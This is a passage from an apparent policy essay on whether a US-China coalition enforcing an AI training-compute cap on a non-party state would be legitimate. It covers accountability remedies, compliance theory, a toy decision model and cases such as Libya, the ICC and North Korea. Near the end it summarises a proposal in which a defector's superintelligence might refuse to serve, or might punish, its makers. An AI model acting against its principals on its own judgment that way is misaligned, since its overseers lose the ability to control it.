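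*Global governance of artificial intelligence and the question of political legitimacy* (2026) asks what should be under legitimate control, who should have a say, and how such governance should come about. Campaigns for or against a compute cap mostly argue about the first question. A state outside the agreement could accept that someone should control large training runs and still object that two governments had appointed themselves to do it.

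Technology companies cannot provide this democratic accountability. In *The Democratization of Global AI Governance and the Role of Tech Companies*, Erman and Furendal accept that these companies may improve accountability and transparency, but say they lack the right kind of authority to make global governance democratic. The companies that signed the Paris Call promised to support outside evaluation. Publishing the results would help people judge the companies' models, but the Malawian farmer still could not remove anyone who ignored the results.

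### How the Executive Council measures up

The Council in the superintelligence draft has standards to meet, since Scher and colleagues set numerical limits on training and conditions for Protective Actions. The other two parts of accountability, information and the power to penalize, exist mainly for the United States and China. Like the World Bank, the Council would be accountable chiefly to those who already control it. The technical body must pass everything it receives to the United States and China. Its director-general may share detailed information with other parties or the public if this may be necessary to reduce the chance of extinction. The Council appoints and can recall the director-general, and its members pay the regular budget, so other countries cannot threaten to withhold money.

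The Council could pass the moral test if it exempted food and medicine from sanctions and avoided killing people. A policy of repeated lethal strikes on projects that nobody had shown to be dangerous would fail. The draft's protection for whistleblowers counts in its favour. It voids contracts that would silence them and has the parties offer asylum to them and their families.

Comparative benefit is harder to judge. If superintelligence would kill everyone, an effective ban would be worth more than almost anything else a government could do. But nobody can observe a catastrophe that did not happen, so N could cite years without one as proof that the cap was unnecessary. The Council must also do better than feasible alternatives. A larger council with the same inspectors and cap might prevent as much danger and be fairer, so the existing Council would have to show why it should have only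 two members.

Integrity depends partly on how an institution behaves. The Council has no record yet, but its design already raises a doubt. Buchanan and Keohane think an institution loses legitimacy if its procedures predictably undermine its own goals, and they suggest that the UN Security Council may do this when its voting rules stop it from preventing atrocities. The draft provides for punishing unjustified Protective Actions, but either permanent power on the Council can veto a finding against itself. Favouritism is also a risk. Buchanan and Keohane cite research showing that in the 1990s the International Monetary Fund relaxed its lending rules for countries with powerful patrons. Exceptions to the cap for medical projects could likewise favour such countries.

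The draft is slightly more open to criticism than its voting rules suggest. A state that takes a Protective Action must publish its purpose and targets. The Council must explain proposed amendments to all parties and invite them to a review conference every three years. But it need not adopt what they recommend, and non-parties have no place in the process. The draft also restricts research that could advance AI, which may make it harder for independent scientists to test the claims behind the cap. Safety evaluations could get an exemption, but the technical body would grant it and the Council could veto it, which is uncomfortably close to letting the agreement's own institutions choose who tests those claims.

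The Council as drafted falls short, mainly because outsiders cannot check or correct it. The exception for emergencies might excuse this for a while, but not for the decades that Scher and colleagues think the halt might have to last. The exception also applies only to an institution that is willing to improve.

### Remedies and their costs

The easiest improvement is to let any state join, and Scher and colleagues want as many countries as possible to do so. The Council of Europe's 2001 cybercrime convention shows the limits of open membership. According to Meyer, in *The first international treaty on AI governance*, it had 76 parties by the end of 2024, but China, Russia, India, Egypt and Indonesia had stayed out. States generally want a say in drafting the treaties they are invited to join, and their unequal status in drafting this one eventually led to new negotiations at the UN, where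 negotiators adopted a second cybercrime treaty in August 2024.

The Council of Europe's AI convention may meet the same resistance. In *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, Hoxtell (2025) found that restricted participation had weakened the convention's democratic legitimacy, though its openness to all states partly made up for this. Observers could speak in the talks, but only the organisation's members could vote. In practice, the European Commission and the United States, an observer, dominated the talks, so a vote may give a small state less influence than it appears to.

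Wide participation also made the convention much weaker. Hoxtell reports that many European governments preferred a treaty that many countries would join to an ambitious one with few members. The convention exempts national security and most activities of private companies. A coalition could hardly make the same exemptions from a cap on training, since companies and armies are the most likely to exceed it. It could more easily admit new members on the existing terms, but N would then accept inspectors and still have no vote.

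The coalition could give N a hearing without requiring it to join. Article 32 of the UN Charter already requires the Security Council to invite a state to join the discussion of a dispute to which it is a party, without a vote, even if that state is not a UN member. Before changing the cap, the coalition could also publish its proposal, invite comments from anyone, and answer the main objections. Administrative lawyers call this notice and comment, and Buchanan and Keohane recommend adapting it for global institutions.

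The main drawback of a hearing is the time it takes. The time available depends on D's hardware. With 10,000 H100 chips, D's run would take just under six days at full speed, or nearly twelve at half speed. Under the draft, a party accused of a violation has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to clarify. The same timetable for N would usually leave room for a hearing before a strike, provided that the coalition noticed the run early. A hearing would also warn D, which might copy its unfinished model to another site, but a threat to bomb the data centre would give the same warning.

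Independent review could protect people after a decision. The Security Council keeps blacklists of people suspected of links to terrorism, and every state must freeze their assets. For years these people could not appeal to an independent body. In 2008 the European Court of Justice ruled for Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman who had never seen the evidence against him. The following year the Council created an ombudsperson to review requests from people on its al-Qaeda list. Since 2011, the ombudsperson's recommendation to remove a name has taken effect unless every member of the sanctions committee rejects it or one member refers it to the full Council.

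That voting rule would suit the coalition. If a panel found that a chip ban or a strike on N was unjustified, its finding would stand unless the United States and China both rejected it, so an attacker could no longer block it alone. The ombudsperson's reviews take months, which is acceptable for chip bans and sanctions but too slow for a strike. For a strike, a few judges could stay on call and see the evidence in private. Intelligence agencies would have to trust the judges with that evidence, and some would refuse. The ombudsperson has had to arrange access to secret material with governments one by one.

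Giving Council seats to states without AI industries would bring in people who bear the risk but have no developer to protect. Scher and colleagues say their Council emulates the International Atomic Energy Agency's Board of Governors, which oversees nuclear inspections. But that board has 35 members, usually including 13 chosen for their advanced nuclear technology, and all the agency's member states elect the other 22 by region. On a much smaller scale, the coalition's Council might add five elected members. If every member kept a veto, decisions would become slower and one government could sell its vote, so the elected members would need a majority rule. More governments would also see intelligence about secret data centres. The Council could limit this by letting elected members vote on the cap and on sanctions while a smaller group handled raw intelligence.

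Finally, rules can expire unless someone renews them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty initially ran for 25 years, after which its parties had to decide whether to extend it. In 1995 they made it permanent, and states without nuclear weapons used the occasion to obtain a stronger review process. Those states have had less leverage since. Buchanan and Keohane similarly suggest that states might periodically reaffirm the treaties that create global institutions.

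The superintelligence draft already has one expiry rule, under which an emergency change to the cap lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. The agreement itself has no end date. An expiry date for the whole cap would be risky, because one member could end the cap by refusing to renew it, and developers might secretly prepare for that day. Letting only the measures against non-parties lapse, perhaps every two years, unless the coalition publishes new evidence and renews them would be safer. N might try to wait out a ban, but the coalition would have to show regularly that the ban was still needed.

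### If N is a dictatorship

The coalition may object that N's rulers have no right to demand accountability when they give none to their own people. Buchanan and Keohane have some sympathy with this objection. They argue that an illegitimate government cannot pass on legitimacy it lacks, and that requiring every state's consent would give a "legitimacy veto to tyrannies". They reject the claim that dropping this requirement would leave weak states defenceless, because powerful states generally threaten them more when acting outside institutions than within them.

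This is a good reason to deny a dictator a veto. It is a much weaker reason to deny N a hearing, because the people living near N's data centres did not choose their government and would still die in a strike. Their interests count whoever rules them. The coalition could hear from N's exiles, scientists and trade unions as well as its ministers, though it would have to choose whom to invite and might prefer those who agreed with it. Keohane has adapted the standard to places that lack both strong government and a genuine democratic public, so people can expect something of the institutions that govern them even if their country has no elections.

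The coalition would also find it awkward to object that only democracies may speak for their people, because China, a one-party state, would hold half the votes on the Council. That principle would disqualify China and leave the United States as the only member, and the consent of the American public alone cannot authorise rules for everyone else.

If N is a democracy, its refusal counts more heavily against the coalition, but Buchanan and Keohane do not treat even a democracy's refusal as final. In their example, a democracy waging an unjust war opposes an institution set up to restrain such wars, and its opposition would not discredit the institution. N and the coalition disagree about whether D's training run is anything like an unjust war, and an independent panel would be better placed to decide that than either of them.

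## How lack of legitimacy affects compliance and defection

An independent panel would slow the coalition down and oblige it to share secrets, but it might also improve compliance, which would give officials who care only about results a reason to accept one. State N and the countries that trade with it may be more willing to follow rules they consider legitimate. This is a prediction about the effects of perceived legitimacy, and it could be false even if N deserves a panel on moral grounds.

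### Three reasons to comply

Franck, in *Legitimacy in the International System* (1988), called it surprising that nations ever obey international law, since so little coercive power backs it. Hurd's *Legitimacy and Authority in International Politics* gives three reasons why anyone might obey a rule: fear of punishment, self-interest, or a belief that the rule is legitimate and ought to be obeyed. A driver might stop at a red light because of a police camera, to avoid a collision, or because she thinks she should. If the road is empty and has no camera, only the third reason remains.

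Hurd expects each motive for compliance to produce a different kind of order. Rule by fear requires a great deal of surveillance, and compliance drops when the enforcer isn't watching. Each use of force also breeds resentment, which makes later voluntary compliance less likely. States that comply out of interest keep recalculating and leave as soon as another option benefits them more. A state that regards a rule as legitimate has made the rule part of how it understands its own interests, so it complies by habit and needs a special reason to stop. Hurd thinks this kind of control takes more resources to establish than coercion but fewer to maintain.

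Hurd points out that people's convictions about legitimacy can also lead them to break laws that conflict with those convictions. If N's public believes that no two countries have the right to rule the rest, N's government might let developer D exceed the cap partly to make that point.

Franck, in *Fairness in International Law and Institutions*, traces such beliefs to "right process". People tend to think a rule fair if its makers followed accepted procedures and officials apply it in the same way. Four features of a rule encourage this belief:

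- Determinacy: the text makes clear what it requires.
- Symbolic validation: ceremonies and emblems, such as the UN flag, mark the rule as authoritative.
- Coherence: the rule treats like cases alike.
- Adherence: the rule fits the community's accepted rules about how to make rules.

Franck illustrates determinacy with two treaties on the seabed. Under a 1958 convention, a coastal state's continental shelf ran to a depth of 200 metres or as far beyond that as anyone could exploit the seabed, which set hardly any limit. A 1982 convention sets the limit with specific distances and depths, which are much harder for a government that wants more seabed to reinterpret.

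A cap of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP is highly determinate. It is weak on adherence, at least from N's perspective, because one of the accepted rules in Franck's account is that only consent can restrict a state's sovereignty. It would also be weak on coherence if members' medical projects got exceptions and N's did not.

The theory is difficult to test. If compliance is the only sign that a state thinks a rule legitimate, no evidence could count against the theory. Hurd considers five kinds of evidence, all imperfect: how often states comply, the reasons they give for complying, the excuses they make for not complying, whether other powers help an institution when it is under threat, and whether fear and interest alone could explain the pattern. Compliance rates cannot separate fear, interest and belief in a rule's legitimacy, since all three produce the same behaviour, and leaders have reasons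 to misdescribe their motives in public. The behaviour of other powers is especially relevant to the coalition, which would need help from countries that have no quarrel with N.

### Why high compliance may prove little

In the early 1990s the lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that states mostly keep their treaties and that punishment has little to do with it. They thought states usually fall short because a text is unclear, they lack the means to comply or circumstances have changed, so consultation and technical help work better than sanctions. If they are right, the coalition could worry much less about enforcement.

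Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, reply that compliance is high because most treaties ask for little. They imagine a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals by 75 per cent has harmed her district's orchestras. She counts mistakes at fifteen concerts in her district and fifteen in a district that made no cuts, finds few in either, and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But her orchestras may have switched to easier pieces. Governments likewise choose their treaties, and they seldom spend years negotiating rules they expect to break.

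Downs and colleagues define a treaty's "depth" as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. They model two countries that would each charge tariffs of 100 per cent without an agreement. When one cheats, the other retaliates by raising its own tariffs for a time. The threat of two periods of retaliation can sustain a tariff cut of 5 per cent. Even a threat to retaliate for ever can sustain a cut of only about 37 per cent, because deeper cuts increase the temptation to cheat faster than they increase the treaty's benefits. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, but the general lesson is that deeper agreements need heavier punishments.

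The Paris Call is shallow in this sense because its signers promise little that they would find burdensome, whereas the cap would be very deep for any country with a leading developer. The coalition could therefore infer almost nothing about compliance with the cap from perfect compliance with the Call.

This argument is a good reason not to expect too much from legitimacy. A better procedure might sway a government that is nearly indifferent between complying and defecting, but probably not one that expects a decisive military advantage from defecting. A model with two countries also leaves out the question of who carries out the punishment. A country that loses from its neighbour's tariffs can raise its own, but the coalition would need dozens of other countries to stop trading with N, and many of them would lose money by doing so.

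### A simple model of N's decision

The following model makes it possible to separate N's own attitude from the attitudes of other states. Its numbers are invented. Suppose N refrains from exceeding the cap if

p × S + V + L > B

where

- p is the chance that the coalition detects the training run,
- S is the cost to N of the sanctions that would follow,
- V is the value to N of continuing to cooperate with the coalition's members,
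- L is the weight N's government gives to the rule's perceived legitimacy, and
- B is what N would gain by defecting.

Now compare a cap that most countries think rightful with the same cap when they think it is an imposition by two great powers.

| | Cap widely seen as legitimate | Cap widely seen as illegitimate |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of detection (p) | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Cost of sanctions (S) | 12 | 9 |
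| Expected sanction (p × S) | 7.2 | 4.5 |
| Value of cooperating (V) | 2 | 2 |
| Weight of legitimacy (L) | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 10.2 | 6.5 |
| Gain from defecting (B) | 10 | 10 |
| N's decision | Refrains | Defects |

The total falls by 3.7. N's own loss of respect for the rule accounts for 1 of this. The other 2.7, nearly three-quarters, comes from third states sharing less intelligence and helping N's companies evade sanctions.

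N was so close to defecting that losing L alone would have made it defect, since the total would then be 9.2. The coalition could make up for that loss by raising the sanction from 12 to a little over 13.3. Once third states have stopped helping, however, it would need a sanction above 16, while the sanction it can deliver has dropped to 9. Replacing third states' help is therefore much harder than making up for N's resentment.

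Different numbers would change the result. If N's government gave legitimacy a weight of 5, as one with strong courts and a law-minded parliament might well do, losing it would matter more than everything third states did. L could also be negative if defying foreigners wins elections. B depends on how dangerous N believes D's model is. If N came to fear the model as much as the coalition does, it would have little to gain from defecting and would comply without threats. Convincing N of the danger could therefore achieve more than any sanction, and N is more likely to believe experts it helped to choose.

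Third states matter least in case A, where the host country can switch off the machines. In case B, they can resell chips to D or report such sales. In case C, the coalition watches N from outside and can hurt it only by restricting its other trade, so both p and S depend heavily on the rest of the world. The two also depend on each other. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a worldwide "pause button" for large training runs, warns that enforcement without verification encourages secret evasion.

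### When third states stopped enforcing

UN sanctions on Libya nearly collapsed in the way the model describes. In 1988 a bomb destroyed an American airliner over the Scottish town of Lockerbie and killed 270 people. The United States and Britain charged two Libyans. Libya refused to hand them over, and in 1992 the Security Council banned flights and arms sales to Libya. Libya said its citizens could not get a fair trial in the United States or Britain and proposed a trial in a neutral country.

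Many African governments came to agree. In June 1998 the Organisation of African Unity resolved that its more than fifty members would stop observing the flight ban on Libya that September unless the United States and Britain accepted a trial in a third country. In August the two governments proposed a Scottish court sitting in the Netherlands. Libya handed over the suspects in April 1999, and the judges convicted one of them in 2001.

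Some African leaders had received Libyan money, and after six years many were tired of the sanctions. But if money had been their only motive, they would have had no reason to make their threat depend on where the trial took place. They asked for a fairer procedure, and the threat lapsed once they got it. Although this is one case and the sanctions were not about technology, it is good evidence that third states may stop enforcing rules they think unfair, and that a concession on procedure can restore their cooperation.

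### The American campaign for non-surrender agreements

The United States, which is not a member of the International Criminal Court, provided a larger test when it tried to weaken the court. From 2002 it asked governments around the world to sign agreements not to surrender Americans to the court. Congress cut off military aid to court members that refused, though it exempted NATO allies and some other partners, and in July 2003 the Bush administration suspended aid to about 35 countries. By 2005 around 100 governments had signed and more than 50 had publicly refused.

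In *Who Keeps International Commitments and Why?* (2007), the political scientist Judith Kelley used the campaign to study why states keep their promises. Such studies usually face the problem Downs and colleagues describe, that states tend to join treaties they already mean to keep. In this case, the United States had asked much the same of members and non-members, and a member that signed was arguably breaking its promise to cooperate with the court. Kelley compared the states that signed with those that refused and examined the reasons governments gave. Members were more likely to refuse, particularly if they had a strong rule of law at home. She concluded that many of them valued the court and thought it wrong to break a commitment.

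Self-interest explains some of the refusals. NATO members risked no military aid, and countries hoping to join the European Union knew that it opposed the agreements. A refusal may also show only that a state could bear the consequences, so Cotton and Odongo (2007) ask what enables some states to withstand pressure from others. Brazil, Kenya and South Africa are stronger evidence that legitimacy mattered, because they lost aid by refusing. But the sums were fairly small, and dozens of court members signed the agreements. The evidence fits an L that is real but modest.

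A government may join the International Criminal Court without respecting it. Simmons and Danner (2010) attribute much of the court's membership to governments' interests. They argue that some governments with violent recent histories joined to make their promise to give up atrocities believable, which could help them negotiate with their opponents.

The campaign also shows that an outsider can influence third states. The United States could not change the court's statute, so it used its aid budget to reduce the number of places where the court could take custody of an American. If N were rich or had something others needed, it could offer its neighbours cheap energy or arms in exchange for ignoring the coalition's sanctions. Neighbours who already thought the cap unfair would presumably accept less.

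### What survey experiments add

Kelley studied governments, while other researchers have tested how ordinary people respond to the way an international body works. They describe bodies with randomly varied features and ask people to judge them. Because each person receives a description at random, differences in the answers show the effect of the features.

*Institutional Sources of Legitimacy for International Organisations* (Lisa Dellmuth, Jan Aart Scholte and Jonas Tallberg, 2019) reports an experiment, run in four countries in different parts of the world, on bodies dealing with economics, security and climate. Both a body's procedures and its results affected whether people thought it legitimate. In judging each, people cared about expertise and fairness as well as democracy. An expert technical body might therefore gain some acceptance without elections, but good results would probably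 not make up entirely for a closed procedure.

A study by Farsan Ghassim, Mathias Koenig-Archibugi and Luis Cabrera (2022) bears more directly on binding states against their will. They asked people in Argentina, China, India, Russia, Spain and the United States to choose between versions of the United Nations that differed in nine respects. Respondents widely supported keeping or increasing the UN's authority over its members, and they wanted control over its decisions to rest with bodies that represented citizens more directly. So people in N might not object to an authority that can overrule their government if it represents them.

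Self-interest also appears in these surveys, where preferences varied with whether a reform would give the respondent's own country more or less influence. Nor do such surveys show what governments will do when billions of dollars or a military lead are at stake, because respondents risk nothing by answering and governments can ignore their publics, more easily in some countries than in others. The experiments support the claim that procedure affects perceived legitimacy, but they don't establish how much perceived legitimacy affects compliance.

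### Backlash against the criminal court

States have also retaliated openly against the court. Just Security reports that Russia issued arrest warrants for court officials in November 2024 over the investigation in Ukraine, and that in 2025 the Trump administration imposed sanctions on judges and the chief prosecutor over investigations of American and Israeli officials. By the end of 2025, the American list included eight judges and three prosecutors. The sanctions freeze any assets in the United States and forbid Americans to do business with those listed. One French judge, Nicolas Guillou, said that companies such as Amazon and PayPal had closed his accounts.

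The American government has objected to trials of non-members' nationals since 1998, so its objection predates this case. But in 2023 President Biden called the court's warrant for President Putin justified, although Russia is not a member either and the court relied on the same kind of territorial jurisdiction. Administrations differ, and Biden noted that the United States did not recognise the court. Even so, a country that objected chiefly to the principle would have objected in both cases. The United States seems to apply the principle more or less strongly depending on who is accused.

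Withdrawals from the International Criminal Court raise the same question about motive. In 2017 Burundi became the first state to leave, after the prosecutor began a preliminary examination of violence there. The Philippines gave notice in March 2018, a month after the prosecutor began examining killings in President Duterte's war on drugs. Hungary announced its withdrawal in April 2025 while hosting Israel's prime minister, whom it was supposed to arrest. Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger, all under military rule, announced theirs that September and called the court an instrument of neocolonial repression.

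Burundi's leaders and Duterte had an obvious personal reason to leave the International Criminal Court, whatever they thought of it. The accusation of colonialism deserves more attention, because by 2016 the court had charged only Africans, and in 2017 the African Union adopted a strategy for collective withdrawal. Yet nearly all the court's African members stayed. The Gambia gave notice in 2016, complaining of bias, but reversed its decision a few months later under a new president, although the court had changed nothing. If perceived bias had been enough to cause withdrawal, many more states would have left. Complaints of bias seem mainly to have given leaders who already wanted to leave a respectable justification.

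According to *States parties to the Rome Statute*, the International Criminal Court still had 125 members in May 2026. Members that stay but do not cooperate may harm it more than those that leave. Askarisirchi (2025) notes that the court has no enforcement body, so it needs states' help to carry out its warrants. When Mongolia failed to arrest Putin in 2024, its government cited its dependence on its neighbours for fuel and electricity. That reason concerns Mongolia's interests, not whether the warrant was rightful.

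Withdrawing from the International Criminal Court did not protect Duterte for long. A withdrawal takes effect after a year, and the court keeps jurisdiction over crimes committed before then. In March 2025, Philippine police arrested him and sent him to The Hague. By then he had fallen out with his successor, President Marcos, so the government probably complied more because of domestic politics than because of any new respect for the court.

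### North Korea's exit from the nuclear treaty

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985. After inspections began in 1992, samples indicated that it had separated more plutonium than it had declared. In February 1993 the International Atomic Energy Agency demanded access to two sites thought to hold nuclear waste. In March North Korea gave the required three months' notice that it would leave the treaty, but it suspended the notice one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect. In January 2003 it revived the notice and said that only one day of the notice period remained. It tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006.

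North Korea is the only state to have left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, reports that it blamed hostile American policy and a resolution by the International Atomic Energy Agency, and that many parties still do not recognise the withdrawal. North Korea had also accused the agency's inspectors of bias. Fairer inspectors are unlikely to have kept it in the treaty, because it had something to hide and wanted a weapon to deter the United States. In the model's terms, B was so large that no plausible L could have outweighed it.

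The attitudes of third states mattered more. In May 1993 the Security Council called on North Korea to reconsider its announced withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but China abstained, and its trade with North Korea softened the effect of outside pressure for years. The Council imposed sanctions after North Korea's 2006 nuclear test and later appointed a panel of experts to report on violations. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the panel's renewal. Eleven countries, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, then set up their own monitoring team, which lacks the UN's authority.

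Russia's veto lowered both the chance of detecting violations and the likely penalty for committing them, as in the model. But Russia had voted for the sanctions itself, and by 2024 it was getting artillery shells from North Korea for its war in Ukraine. Third states can stop helping to enforce rules for reasons unrelated to legitimacy. Even a coalition with scrupulously fair rules would have to deal with governments that profit from breaking them.

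### Interest and exit in an AI agreement

Recent work on AI mostly asks whether restraint would serve the great powers' interests. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint on frontier development is the rational choice for both the United States and China. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts from a one-off prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting, no matter what the other does. In Root's model, mutual cooperation yields the most economic growth, but the two countries end up sabotaging each other.

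These conclusions conflict less than they seem to. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained, and that shared warning signs and enforceable brakes could provide this confidence without trust. Martin and Kelly likewise rely on constraints that others can verify and audit. If they are right, confidence depends heavily on the coalition's inspectors, and an outsider such as N, which has not admitted any, weakens it for everyone.

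The terms of a deal also affect compliance. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) expects China to refuse any deal that would fix it permanently in second place, and wants the United States to be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual one. N could have stronger grounds for the same objection, since the cap might fix it in third place or lower. A threat might still get N to agree, but on Hurd's account the agreement would last only as long as N's fear, and the coalition may need the cap to last for decades.

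Finke examines how such an agreement might end. The paper assumes that NATO's members and China have signed a limit on training compute, that some states with a smaller but real capacity for advanced AI have not, and that nobody can switch off another country's chips. Under those assumptions, Finke thinks the great powers' main reason to comply is to protect their reputations. Perceived legitimacy therefore matters, because a state that breaks a rule others resent may look brave rather than unreliable. N has even less reputation to lose, because it never agreed to the limit.

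Finke proposes that the agreement run for five years while a new organisation works out when it would be safe to relax the limit. The parties could then accept the organisation's conditions, extend the agreement by two years or end it. A party could also withdraw on four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances, compared with twelve months in the draft by Scher and colleagues. Four months is roughly the fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre, so if an outsider obtained enough chips to reach the limit and started building, the parties would have time to withdraw and stay ahead.

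Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up. Outsiders therefore weaken the agreement even before they defect, because the parties want an exit in case one does. An easy exit makes each party less sure of the others. Bringing N in on terms it could accept would remove one reason for the exit, even if N had no respect for the coalition.

Finke must also account for the opposite risk, that parties will break an agreement that leaves them too little freedom. Governments may quickly change their view of AI's risks and benefits, and a government that cannot lawfully leave may cheat. Lengthening the notice period or punishing those who leave could therefore turn some open withdrawals into secret violations.

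*Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks* (Manheim, 2026) proposes deterring defection by having countries and companies agree publicly that anyone who defects should lose more than they gain. Downs and colleagues set much the same minimum for an effective punishment. Manheim's new idea is that the superintelligence a defector builds might itself enforce the agreement. If it shared human values, it would understand treachery and might refuse to reward its makers, or might punish them. If it did not care about treachery, its makers would have been even more foolish to build it, because they could not trust it either. Manheim claims only that such an agreement would shift incentives somewhat.

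The idea currently gives N little reason to comply. N does not think D is building a superintelligence, so it would put the chance of this punishment near zero. The proposal also needs broad agreement on which rules count, which two governments cannot supply by themselves. Finally, treachery ordinarily means betraying someone's trust, as a party would plainly do if it secretly exceeded the cap. N, however, would be openly doing what it had always refused to give up.
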